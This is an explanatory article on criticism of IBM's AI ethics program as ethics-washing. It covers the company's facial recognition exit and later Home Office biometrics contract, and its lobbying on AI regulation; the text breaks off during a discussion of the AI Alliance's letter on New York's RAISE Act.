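# Criticism of IBM's AI ethics program as ethics-washing, and the replies

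## What is IBM's AI ethics program, and what does it mean to call it ethics-washing?

IBM is an American technology company that sells software, cloud computing and consulting to businesses and governments. In 2018 it published principles for its work on artificial intelligence, and in 2019 it set up an internal ethics board to put them into practice. The company presents this program as a reason to trust its products and as a model for other firms. Digital-rights groups and some journalists say it mainly serves IBM's reputation. That is an accusation of ethics-washing, which means signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. The dispute is mainly about IBM's sales of surveillance technology, its lobbying over AI law, and how much the board can stop.

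### The principles, the board and the office

IBM began working on AI ethics before it published its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, joined in 2015 as the company's global leader for AI ethics and, as Fortune (2021) reported, gathered 40 colleagues for the work that led to the board. In January 2017 Ginni Rometty, then chief executive, announced three principles for what IBM called the "Cognitive Era" at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017). The 2018 principles kept the first idea from that list, that AI exists to augment human intelligence.

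IBM's published text has three headings. Under "The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence", the company promises that its systems will extend what people can do rather than replace them, and that it will invest in retraining. Under "Data and insights belong to their creator", it promises clients that they will keep their data and whatever IBM's AI derives from it. IBM says it will use the data only with the client's agreement and for purposes named in the contract, and that it builds no back doors into its products for any government. Under "New technology, including AI systems, must be transparent and explainable", IBM promises to make clear when and why its products use AI, where the main data came from and how it trained the systems. It concedes that nobody can fully eliminate bias and says it tests for bias continually.

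The "creator" in the second heading is IBM's client. A police department that runs its records through an IBM system owns the results, while the people in those records get little from the principle beyond IBM's general promise to obey privacy law. None of the three headings rules out any kind of customer or use. Read literally, they allow IBM to sell surveillance software to the police, provided that the software assists officers, the police keep their data and IBM explains how the product works. IBM has since read into them a stricter standard than the 2018 text contains. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* quotes the chief executive's 2020 letter to Congress about facial recognition, which lists mass surveillance and racial profiling alongside any purpose "not consistent with our values and Principles of Trust and Transparency".

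The same document contains a good deal of policy advocacy. IBM opposes taxes on automation and rules that would keep data inside national borders, and it prefers voluntary industry practice for cybersecurity.

IBM now also publishes a reworded version, under which technology should "augment human capabilities", rest on "responsible data governance" and be "open and transparent". This version omits the promise not to replace people and the heading about ownership. IBM has kept the older wording online and updated it to mention watsonx, its current AI platform, so the company can be held to both versions.

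The board dates from 2019 and was still called the AI Ethics Board in November 2024. IBM has since renamed it the IBM Responsible Technology Board, and it now also covers other emerging technologies such as quantum computing. The Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology works alongside the board. It handles privacy and AI compliance and, according to IBM's *Building trust in AI*, helps to simplify and automate those tasks. IBM created the post of chief privacy officer in 2000, long before the board. Christina Montgomery, who later held the post, said in IAPP's *IBM's CPO 'on the cutting edge' of technology in privacy* that the company wanted someone who could, among other things, make an AI ethics board operational.

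IBM says that the board "provides governance and decision-making" as the company develops, deploys and uses AI, and that the company uses the board to hold itself accountable. In a five-year review that the Office wrote, IBM (2024) describes staff in each business unit who look for ethically risky projects and pass the harder ones up to the board. IBM also says that all employees take yearly training in AI ethics and that the board has written a white paper on the risks of generative AI. By IBM's account, the paper grew into a catalogue of more than 60 risks and then into a feature of watsonx.governance, a product that IBM sells.

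### From greenwashing to ethics-washing

The word "ethics-washing" copies "greenwashing", which means advertising more concern for the environment than one has or acts on. An early use in print is in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), a short chapter by Ben Wagner, a technology-policy researcher then in Vienna. In a footnote, Wagner credited the term to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May.

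Wagner argued that governments that could not or would not regulate were turning to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option, and that companies welcomed this. He described a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted but disclaimed any responsibility for a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which had been shared without a legal basis. Wagner was equally critical of the European Commission, which proposed to derive ethics guidelines from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it could simply have enforced the Charter.

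He did not reject all ethical frameworks, but to take one seriously he wanted at least six things: early and regular involvement of the people affected, independent outside oversight, openness about why decisions were made, a stable list of values with reasons for choosing them, no use of ethics as a substitute for human rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the framework and the law conflict. IBM's AI ethics board is made up of the company's own managers, so it does not by itself provide outside oversight.

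The charge reached a wider public in April 2019, after Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and dissolved it about a week later. Wagner told O'Brien and Lerman (2019), in *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns*, that ethics-washing meant pretending to do ethical things and using ethics as a tool for some other end, "like avoiding regulation". Others quoted in the article were less critical. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the companies' efforts "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", though he thought it was too early to tell whether they worked. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to sit on Google's council, did not believe it was just for show. She said companies worry about liability and want to be able to show that they tried. That motive is also self-interested, but it gives a firm some reason to let its ethics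 staff do real work.

### Intention or behaviour

Wagner's 2019 description depends on a company's aims, which outsiders can seldom establish. Three philosophers and policy researchers, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), addressed this problem in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*. In a large academic database, they found only 20 English-language documents with the term "ethics-washing" in their titles, abstracts or keywords, 15 of which defined it. They reduced the overlapping definitions to one, in which ethics-washing is signalling about ethics combined with an intention or behaviour that does not sufficiently match the signal.

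They chose to focus on behaviour because they want to help consumers, journalists and regulators judge a company from outside, and outsiders can observe its conduct but not its motives. They do not object to discussing intentions.

Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics-washing. Critics judge a company against its own stated commitments, so they don't need to settle which ethical theory is true before making the charge. But the less a company promises, the harder it is to show that it has fallen short, and IBM's 2018 principles promise rather little about whom it will sell to. The definition also doesn't specify how large the gap between what a company says and what it does must be. In a footnote, Biddle and colleagues suggest weighing the size of the gap together with the harm it may do, so overstating how well one has tested a system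 that can lead to a false arrest is worse than ordinary exaggeration.

The same act can be ethics-washing under one version and not the other. If IBM had given up facial recognition in 2020 only because the business was losing money, told Congress that it was acting for racial justice, and then never sold the technology again, this would be ethics-washing judged by intention. It would not be ethics-washing judged by behaviour, since IBM would have done what it said it would do. Peter Fussey, a sociologist who had studied police trials of facial recognition in London, took something like the second view at the time. In Computer Weekly's *IBM divests from facial recognition market*, he said that the motive might be "ethic-washing" for all anyone knew, but he found the decision interesting for how it changed the debate.

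The behavioural definition also rules out some easy evidence against IBM. Rossi and her co-chair on the board compare governance to the brakes on a car, which allow the driver to go faster. The program probably does exist at least partly for the sake of business, as a critic could argue from this remark, and IBM hardly hides it. But the remark isn't evidence of whether the company keeps its commitments. The definition does have a limitation, since it helps only where outsiders can see the conduct in question.

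### The opposite worry

Critics can also use the label too freely. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that technology companies use the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation, but she also criticised their critics. She used "ethics bashing" to mean treating ethics as nothing more than ethics boards and voluntary codes, so that contempt for the boards extends to moral reasoning itself. She traced it to the mistaken beliefs that ethics is a communications strategy, that philosophy competes with political organising, and that moral philosophy is an ivory-tower distraction from practical problems.

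Bietti gives an example in her revised version, in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). Paul Nemitz, who defends binding AI law, had asked which AI challenges society could leave to ethics and which needed enforceable rules. Bietti replied that people cannot write or interpret law without making moral judgments, and that morality, taken seriously, itself requires effective laws and outside checks on companies.

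Bietti still concludes that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong" by the standards of moral philosophy, because companies do not value the inquiry for its own sake and do the work under conditions that prevent it from having good effects. She also discusses Facebook's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on disputed posts. The simpler accusation misses the possibility that such a board may bring some needed transparency to its own narrow subject while drawing attention away from the algorithms that decide what users see.

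In IBM's case, this means judging the ethics work separately from how the company uses it. AI Fairness 360, which IBM released for free and later donated to the Linux Foundation, is a toolkit for detecting bias in AI models. Its quality does not depend on what IBM sells to the police, and the toolkit does not justify those sales.

### Three charges against IBM

What critics hold against IBM comes down to three complaints, and they need different evidence.

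One criticism is that IBM improved its reputation while giving up little. Privacy International's *IBM (not) ending facial recognition* called the 2020 announcement a "PR stunt", and *IBM's facial recognition*, from the European digital-rights network EDRi, also treated it as public relations. Potoroaca's *IBM says it will no longer make "general purpose" facial recognition tech* described sceptics who thought IBM had found a flattering way to drop an unprofitable line of business. IBM itself has openly linked its ethics to its reputation. Its corporate responsibility report for 2017 presented the principles as showing how it had earned its reputation as a responsible steward of data. Whether the criticism is fair depends on how much IBM gave up and whether it kept its word afterwards.

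Another complaint, the closest to Wagner's, is that IBM used ethics to shape or forestall law. IBM says that for as long as the board has existed, it has argued for "precision regulation", meaning rules aimed at risky uses of a technology rather than the technology itself, and that it supported the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act. A company with that public record is not simply avoiding regulation. But in 2019 IBM also opposed an outright ban on police use of facial recognition, according to TechHQ's *IBM scraps facial recognition citing racial profiling concerns*, and it counts policy advocacy among the board's tasks. One board member credits the board with educating lawmakers. The more plausible accusation is therefore that IBM uses its ethical reputation to get the laws it prefers. Testing that means comparing its public positions with its lobbying.

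The remaining complaint is that the board lacks power. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, warned that ethical codes may deflect criticism "without ceding any power" over how companies develop and apply technology. Biddle and colleagues describe a symbolic ethics office, which a company advertises as promoting ethical values but which does not change what the company does. IBM's descriptions of its board's power have varied. An early commitment, quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was to a body that would "discuss, advise and guide", while later descriptions mention decisions. Evidence that the board has power would have to be projects that it stopped or altered.

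One accusation of ethics-washing against IBM could be true and another false. A board with a firm veto over products would not change the company's lobbying, and a costly exit from facial recognition would prove nothing about the board.

Much of the academic literature is about technology companies in general, so it can't be used to decide between these possibilities. Wagner's cases are DeepMind and the European Commission. Biddle and colleagues work mainly from Google's short-lived council, and Bietti mentions IBM only in passing, among companies that published principles or scaled back facial recognition after pressure from activists. Their conclusions can't be assumed to apply to IBM, because Taylor and Dencik's *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), which drew on interviews with people in industry, activists and scholars, found considerable variation in how firms use ethics. The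 World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021) does look closely at IBM, and presents the company's "ethics journey" as an example that can encourage other organisations to follow.

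## Was leaving facial recognition a sacrifice, and has IBM kept its promise?

In June 2020, IBM said it had left general-purpose facial recognition, and members of Congress and civil-liberties advocates praised the announcement. Critics replied that the company was giving up something it no longer wanted, and three years later some of them accused it of breaking its word. Judging either complaint requires knowing what IBM sold before 2020 and exactly what it said it would stop selling.

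### Video surveillance in New York and Davao City

From 2007 IBM worked as a subcontractor on a camera system for the New York police. Its software took stills of people from the footage and labelled them by features such as clothing colour, so that officers could search hours of video for someone who fitted a description. Facial recognition, by contrast, measures a face to identify the person. In 2018 Type Investigations, an investigative newsroom working with The Intercept, used internal IBM documents and interviews with former staff to show that the police had given IBM footage of thousands of people who knew nothing about it. By 2012 IBM was using such footage to refine searches by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone.

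The New York police replied that they had only evaluated these tools. IBM had licensed the software for 512 cameras, but the department said it tested the analytics on fewer than 50, told testers not to use the skin-tone search and dropped the program in 2016. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher who worked on the project, called this misleading, saying IBM would not have explored such features if the police had said they didn't want them. The reply also covers only New York. IBM put some of the search features on general sale in 2013, and a campus police force in California said the features had helped it find two suspects in a sexual-assault case. In 2017 IBM released a version that could tag people as "Asian", "Black" or "White". The New York police say they rejected an upgrade because it included a search by ethnicity.

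Most of this happened before IBM published its 2018 principles, so it can't show that the company broke them. IBM's answer to the reporters is more revealing. The company did not comment on whether the software could be used for racial profiling, but pointed out that it had been among the first to adopt principles for trust and transparency, and that it was releasing annotations for more than a million images to make up for the lack of diverse data in facial analysis. IBM took the photographs for this dataset from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Better data may well reduce errors on darker faces, but the reporters had asked about profiling, and greater accuracy doesn't make a search by skin tone less of a profiling risk.

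IBM's sale to Davao City in the Philippines mainly raised the question of whom the company would accept as a customer. In June 2012 IBM agreed to upgrade the city's police command centre for just over $3 million. Three years earlier, Human Rights Watch had reported that death squads there killed street children and petty criminals, and that officials and police were involved in some cases. Rodrigo Duterte, later the country's president, had been mayor for most of that period, and his daughter signed the deal. Local officials told The Intercept for *Inside the Video Surveillance Program IBM Built for Philippine Strongman Rodrigo Duterte* (2019) that the system had helped them in anti-drug operations, especially by letting them search footage for people by their physical features. A former army consultant could not rule out that the data had played a part in killings, but that is not evidence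 that it did.

IBM has said, most recently in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from IBM to allegations about sale of surveillance technology*, that it has supplied nothing to the Davao centre since 2012 and never supplied facial recognition. The first claim is hard to reconcile with an IBM disclosure of April 2013, which presented the system as still to come. The evidence on the second claim conflicts. A promotional video from 2015 shows an IBM tool called Face Capture drawing boxes around the faces of pedestrians in Davao, but the head of the city's emergency-call centre said that the city never formally deployed it. IBM's denial may be accurate even if the city did use the tool, because capturing and storing a face is different from recognising it. But police could search for a suspect by build or clothing without any facial recognition, and IBM would not say whether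 it had checked the human-rights risks before the sale, although its own human-rights statement cites United Nations principles that call for such checks.

### From withdrawal to a campaign against bans

On 23 April 2019 IBM withdrew the product, Intelligent Video Analytics, from marketing. A surviving copy of that day's announcements from IBM (2019) lists the withdrawal in one line among more than two dozen notices about servers, storage and other software. The trade site IPVM investigated after IBM did not appear at a large security exhibition. According to Type Investigations' *IBM withdraws video analytics surveillance product following media scrutiny* (2019), IPVM attributed the withdrawal to press coverage of human-rights concerns and to poor sales. IBM did not answer requests for comment. IBM had already taken the product at the centre of these two controversies off the market when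 it wrote to Congress the following year.

IBM had not yet turned against facial recognition. San Francisco had banned its use by city agencies, and other places were considering restrictions. In November 2019, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, and a colleague argued in *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition* that "blanket bans" would deprive the public of useful and possibly life-saving applications. They distinguished three technologies. Face detection establishes only that an image contains a face. Authentication, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many matching compares a face with a database to identify the person.

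Montgomery and her colleague wanted export controls, above all for one-to-many matching, along with mandatory public reports on police use and human checks on the results. They also wanted mass surveillance and racial profiling to be off-limits. But they listed finding suspects faster among the benefits of one-to-many matching, so they were not asking police to give it up. Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union objected, in Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019), that IBM's proposal would "clear the way" for an authoritarian technology that the public and elected legislatures opposed. Montgomery was candid about the commercial side, telling Axios that without trust, "you're going to see calls for bans".

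### The letter of 8 June 2020

Two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress. Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reproduces the letter with commentary. Most of it is about police reform and job training. Krishna also wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and would not condone the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" American police should use facial recognition, but did not say they should stop. In the same passage he recommended AI, body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques" for police work, provided that vendors and users tested AI for bias and had the tests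 audited and reported.

Krishna did not define "general purpose". The phrase most naturally means software that IBM sells off the shelf for any use, which would leave the company free to build a face-matching system for one client. Privacy International raised this at the time, asking whether IBM would still consider selling customised products. EDRi wrote to IBM on 25 June to ask how it defined the phrase, which contracts would end and whether the policy applied outside the United States. EDRi said Montgomery's one-page reply answered none of its fifteen questions.

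IBM's spokespeople described a broader exit than Krishna had. In Consumer Reports' *IBM Exits Facial Recognition Business, Citing Concerns Over Racial Bias*, one said that the company would no longer develop, update or sell facial recognition products, though it might keep working on software that recognises objects. Computer Weekly reported that IBM had told The Verge it would stop research too. But in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, IBM said that it would support existing clients as needed. A person familiar with its thinking also said that it would keep face scans for unlocking devices. Most readers saw the story under headlines such as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology*, which left out the words "general purpose".

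### What the exit cost, and what it achieved

The financial loss was probably small. Julie Bhusal Sharma, an analyst at the investment-research firm Morningstar, said in Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020) that she did not expect much impact on a company of IBM's size. She also noted that IBM did not publish its facial recognition revenue, so outsiders cannot calculate the loss. TechCrunch suggested that the business earned little if anything, according to Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement*. The product also had a poor record. Researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that IBM's software made errors on almost 35 percent of darker-skinned women and on fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

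A promise can be sincere even if it requires little sacrifice, and in one comparison IBM gave up more than its rivals. Access Partnership's *AP Primer to Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) noted that IBM was giving up a whole line of business, with private as well as public customers. Microsoft sacrificed little with its later pledge, since it said it had never sold facial recognition to law enforcement.

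Privacy International objected to IBM's other police business. Its researcher Eva Blum-Dumontet told the Law Society Gazette (*IBM pledge to shelve facial-rec tech over bias concerns*, 2020) that it was "very cynical" of IBM to ask for a national dialogue after years of promoting "smart cities" in which police processed data from cameras and sensors. Privacy International also pointed to predictive policing, including a system IBM sold to police in Atlanta in 2012 for classifying high-risk offenders. Krishna's letter did not end any of this, and his support for police data analytics suggests that IBM meant to stay in the market. This objection is better than the one about revenue because it doesn't depend on figures that IBM doesn't publish.

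IBM says it made the decision over months and told customers before Congress. The person familiar with the matter traced the decision to more than two years of criticism from human-rights and privacy advocates. If so, IBM did not improvise its exit in response to the protests. But it announced an existing business decision in a letter on racial justice, which invites the charge of public relations.

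Some observers thought the motive mattered less than the effect. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies facial recognition, granted that one could question the size of the sacrifice but thought IBM's exit clearly helped by putting pressure on other companies. Stephanie Hare, an independent researcher, said that technology companies drop unprofitable products all the time but do not usually write to Congress to make a political point. The sociologist Peter Fussey took no position on IBM's motive but thought the exit would make it harder to dismiss regulation as hostile to innovation.

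Events soon seemed to support them. Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020) reported that on 10 June Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, for a year. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021, and both companies' restrictions were still in force in 2023. It is uncertain how much IBM influenced these decisions, since all three companies faced the same protests and advocacy groups had pressed Amazon to stop since at least 2018. IBM later followed up on part of the letter, when Christopher Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, urged Congress to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act.

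EDRi instead saw Amazon's pause as a reason to ban biometric mass surveillance by law. Amazon had promoted Rekognition to police for years before it suspended their use of it, and a company that makes such a decision voluntarily can also reverse it. Selinger's point is compatible with this, since one company's exit can do some good and still be a poor substitute for law. Katie McInnis of Consumer Reports criticized companies for applying their own definitions of what violates "basic human rights and freedoms".

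### The Home Office contracts

Later in 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, extended an existing contract with IBM for £7 million, without a competitive tender, to help build the National Law Enforcement Data Service. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM's part included an interface for searching police databases, while the Police National Database's existing algorithm did the matching. Privacy International objected that the service would give officers fast access to large amounts of sometimes inaccurate data and could worsen the over-policing of minorities. The contract is weak evidence that IBM broke its promise, since the company was supplying access to someone else's matching software.

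The larger contract is a better test. IBM and the Home Office concluded it on 28 June 2023, and the Home Office (2023) published the award on 21 July. The ministry first gave the value as £65.7 million, then corrected this to £54.7 million without VAT. That sum covers a first term of five years, to June 2028, and a possible three more. IBM is to run a platform that matches fingerprints and faces for police, immigration and passport services, in five stages:

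1. IBM takes over the existing platform and its searches of fingerprints from crime scenes against recorded prints.
2. The other police fingerprint searches move to the platform.
3. Immigration records move across, and with them comes a face-matching algorithm. The Home Office calls this stage "an enabler for Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement".
4. Passport records and further immigration collections follow.
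5. The platform provides face matching for the police.

The plan IBM signed up to therefore included police face matching. This is a form of one-to-many matching, which IBM had warned the US Commerce Department about in September 2020. IBM described it then as the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling and other human-rights abuses, in a submission quoted by CIOReviewIndia's *IBM Calls For Limiting Export Of Facial Recognition Software* (2020).

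Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK told Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, that IBM was "willing to step over the body and memory of George Floyd" for a contract. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International said that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human-rights law. IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the 2020 commitments. He said the platform helps police and immigration services identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photos. He also said it is not used in mass surveillance and cannot accept video, which is typically needed to pick a face out of a crowd.

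The platform's progress since then is hard to follow. In December 2025 the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) named Idemia, a biometrics company, as supplier of the algorithm for a new national police matching service under the Strategic Facial Matching project. In March 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) that police would test the service "in the coming months" before any decision on a wider rollout. Neither document mentions IBM, so neither shows what stage its platform has reached. The Home Office has also refused to release its data-protection assessments for the project, and the Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025).

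### The wording and the public promise

It is difficult to show that IBM broke the letter as worded. A platform built to one ministry's specification is not "general purpose" in any ordinary sense. Krishna also wrote of "IBM" software, and the police algorithm apparently comes from Idemia, although that would be no defence if he had condemned the use itself. In its September 2020 submission, IBM asked for limits on exports to repressive governments, as Shepardson (2020) reported in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*, and for licensing rules that took account of a country's human-rights record. It did not call for an end to one-to-many matching everywhere.

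On the uses IBM condemned, Mufti's point about video has some force, because live facial recognition scans everyone who walks past a camera, while a search of stored images starts from a picture of a particular person. In 2024, according to the parliamentary research office POST, live systems in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces, and police ran about 253,000 searches of stored images. But the pictures for those searches often come from CCTV, so a platform that takes no video can still identify people whom cameras have filmed in public. It also matters who is in the database. POST notes that police have already run face searches on the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people. The fourth stage puts passport records on IBM's platform, though the Home Office did not say in its award notice that police would be able to search them there. If they can, the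 claim that this is not mass surveillance becomes much weaker.

If Mahmoudi is right, the contract breaks IBM's promise, because Krishna's letter also ruled out violations of basic human rights. British courts have not gone that far. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, but the force later resumed using it. On present evidence, the contract does not clearly break the promise.

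It does break the promise as the public understood it. People who heard in 2020 that IBM would stop developing and selling facial recognition, because of what police might do with it, would not have expected it to sign a contract three years later for a platform that matches faces for the police. IBM's own spokespeople had described the exit in those broad terms, so journalists alone were not to blame for any misunderstanding. EDRi gave IBM an early chance to say which contracts it would still accept, and IBM did not take it.

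## Does IBM's lobbying contradict its public stance on accountable AI?

IBM publicly asks for AI laws, so nobody can fairly accuse it of opposing all regulation. Critics can still say that it wants rules that fall mainly on other companies, and that a coalition it helped found opposes the rest. Most of what IBM itself has told lawmakers matches its published position. Its statements on legal liability are harder to defend, as is its chief executive's support for blocking state AI laws before any federal law existed to replace them.

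### What IBM asks lawmakers to do

IBM calls its position "precision regulation". It used the idea in 2019 to argue against bans on facial recognition and extended it to AI in general in January 2020. Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*, wrote for the company's policy unit that it was "past time to move from principles to policy". Under the proposal, every company that provides or owns an AI system would first make a rough assessment of the harm the system could do, based on its purpose, how much it acts without human involvement and how heavily its users rely on it. Low-risk systems would need little more. For high-risk systems, the company would have to make a deeper assessment, document it in detail and keep it for auditors.

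In this scheme, providers supply research, tools and interfaces, while owners train, run or control the models used commercially. A company can be both. Both groups would appoint someone responsible for AI ethics, disclose what a system is for, explain its important recommendations and test it for bias. Owners would also be responsible for complying with anti-discrimination law, and for many uses they would keep testing after release. In later statements, IBM divides companies slightly differently, into developers and deployers, and counts a company that trains a model as a developer.

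The proposal is less strict than this list of duties suggests. IBM thought governments could get companies to test for bias by promoting agreed standards, "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". It suggested incentives such as a safe harbour, which would give companies some protection from liability if they certified that they followed those standards.

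Christina Montgomery, co-chair of IBM's ethics board, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that regulation should focus on how AI is used. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and said that the rules for those products depend mainly on their use. She wanted the strictest rules for uses such as credit, housing and employment, with compulsory impact assessments. She said that regulating generative AI itself, without regard to its applications, would be "a serious error". But she also asked Congress to make developers disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on, which would regulate the makers of models as well as uses of AI.

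In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, her written answers of 5 June to the senators' follow-up questions, Montgomery (2023) said IBM wanted a federal law to override state laws "addressing similar concerns". It wanted government agencies to enforce the rules, and opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue under the new law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the hearing that AI needed a new framework for liability. Montgomery disagreed, saying existing common law would settle most cases. She also said AI should not get the immunity that Section 230, a 1996 American law, gives online platforms for what their users post.

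### A hiring tool under two kinds of law

Suppose a retailer ranks job applicants with a program that a software company built on a general-purpose language model trained by a third company. A law on how AI is used would require very different work from these companies than a law on AI models. The law on models considered here is New York's RAISE Act as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, before the governor rewrote it.

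| | A law on uses, following IBM's proposals | A law on the largest models, such as the original RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Tells applicants about the AI, assesses its impact and keeps checking for discrimination | Owes nothing |
| Software company | Tests the program for bias before selling it and documents how it works | Owes nothing, unless it trains a very large model itself |
| Model developer | Discloses technical information and training data | Publishes a safety plan, reports serious incidents and holds back a model that poses an unreasonable risk |

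The law on uses does much more than the original RAISE Act for an applicant whom the program unfairly rejects. The Act addressed "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a chemical or biological weapon. The harm from a biased ranking falls far below that threshold.

A law that regulates uses of AI is much weaker against the weapon. The deployer is a criminal who will not file an impact assessment, and the developer may be the last law-abiding company in the chain. Krishna took this kind of danger seriously in October 2023, when he told Armitage (2023) that misuse of AI for bioterrorism or attacks on infrastructure was "a good topic to worry about". Precision regulation suits hiring well, but it leaves a gap that the RAISE Act was meant to fill. Legislators can pass both kinds of law. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Trump tried to block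 state AI regulations* (2026) described states as looking at both how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

### What IBM sells

IBM has a large commercial stake in who bears these duties. IBM (2025) put its "AI book of business" at more than $9.5 billion in October 2025. It sells watsonx.governance, software that helps companies manage AI risks and comply with AI law. It also sells consulting on the same subject, and duties on deployers create customers for both. A post on an IBM community site, IBM (2023), said watsonx.governance could address the points about transparency, bias and risk management in Montgomery's testimony.

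IBM also develops AI models called Granite and promotes open models, which other people can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Cox (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of David Cox* that banks "don't need models that can solve physics problems" and that smaller, specialised models can outperform them at some financial tasks. The original RAISE Act covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so IBM's smaller models would probably have been exempt. But IBM sells AI services built around openness, so it has reason to worry if others stop releasing large open models.

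None of this makes precision regulation a bad idea. Rules on uses would burden IBM too, since it supplies AI for sensitive work and uses AI for its own staff's tasks. But IBM's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at which duties it resists.

### Europe

The European record contains more criticism of the industry than evidence about IBM. IBM had a seat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the result ethics-washing. He complained that the group had dropped the "red lines" in its early drafts, including ones on autonomous weapons and on governments scoring their citizens. His complaint is serious, but it concerns the whole group and doesn't establish what IBM's representative argued for. Fortune (2020) reported that IBM had advised a European committee that recommended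 avoiding unnecessarily prescriptive rules. This fits IBM's general position, but the report doesn't show how much of the advice came from IBM.

In 2023, while the EU's AI Act was under negotiation, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, published *The lobbying ghost in the machine*. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* accused American technology companies of weakening the Act through direct pressure, covert groups and industry-funded experts. According to the group, the Parliament and the Council had both postponed discussing rules for general-purpose AI after this campaign. The paper's summary names Google, Microsoft and Meta but attributes nothing to IBM. IBM was publicly arguing for rules on uses of AI at the time, so it may have liked the outcome, but that isn't evidence that it took part in the campaign.

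When the European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, IBM (2024) applauded it as "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and offered watsonx.governance to companies that had to comply. The final Act mainly regulates risky uses, but it also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and so goes further than IBM's own proposals.

Since then, IBM has sought to limit further rules and shape how the Act works. IBM's *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024) asked policymakers to make the Act succeed "rather than introducing more regulation". It said that AI companies such as IBM should be "closely associated" with the drafting of codes and guidelines, and that authorities should help companies comply as well as enforce the law. It also asked the EU to distinguish companies that serve other businesses, as IBM does, from those that serve consumers. Regulated companies commonly make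 such requests, and regulators often need their technical knowledge. But helping to draft the rules can still let a company soften duties it has praised in public, so the praise alone is weak evidence of what IBM wanted those duties to be.

### The AI Alliance in California and New York

The strongest material for critics comes from the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023. The alliance says it started with over 50 founding members and collaborators, including universities and public research bodies as well as companies.

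In 2024 the AI Alliance opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most expensive AI models. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explained that the bill would have required developers to test whether their models could enable mass-casualty events, severe cyberattacks or the creation of weapons, including biological ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of being held responsible for everything people did with them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that the bill asked companies to meet the standards that apply to most other products, and that "liability is alien to tech". The AI Alliance took a position close to Meta's and said that a veto would allow "a more balanced approach". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September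 2024.

On 10 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the leaders of New York's legislature that the state's RAISE Act was "unworkable" and would amount to a de facto ban on releasing large open models there. Its central argument was that developers can't control how other people run a published open model or what they build with it, so they can't prevent every harmful use and should not be liable for it. The Alliance also objected that the bill did not make clear when a developer should have foreseen a harm, and that the amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of risk.

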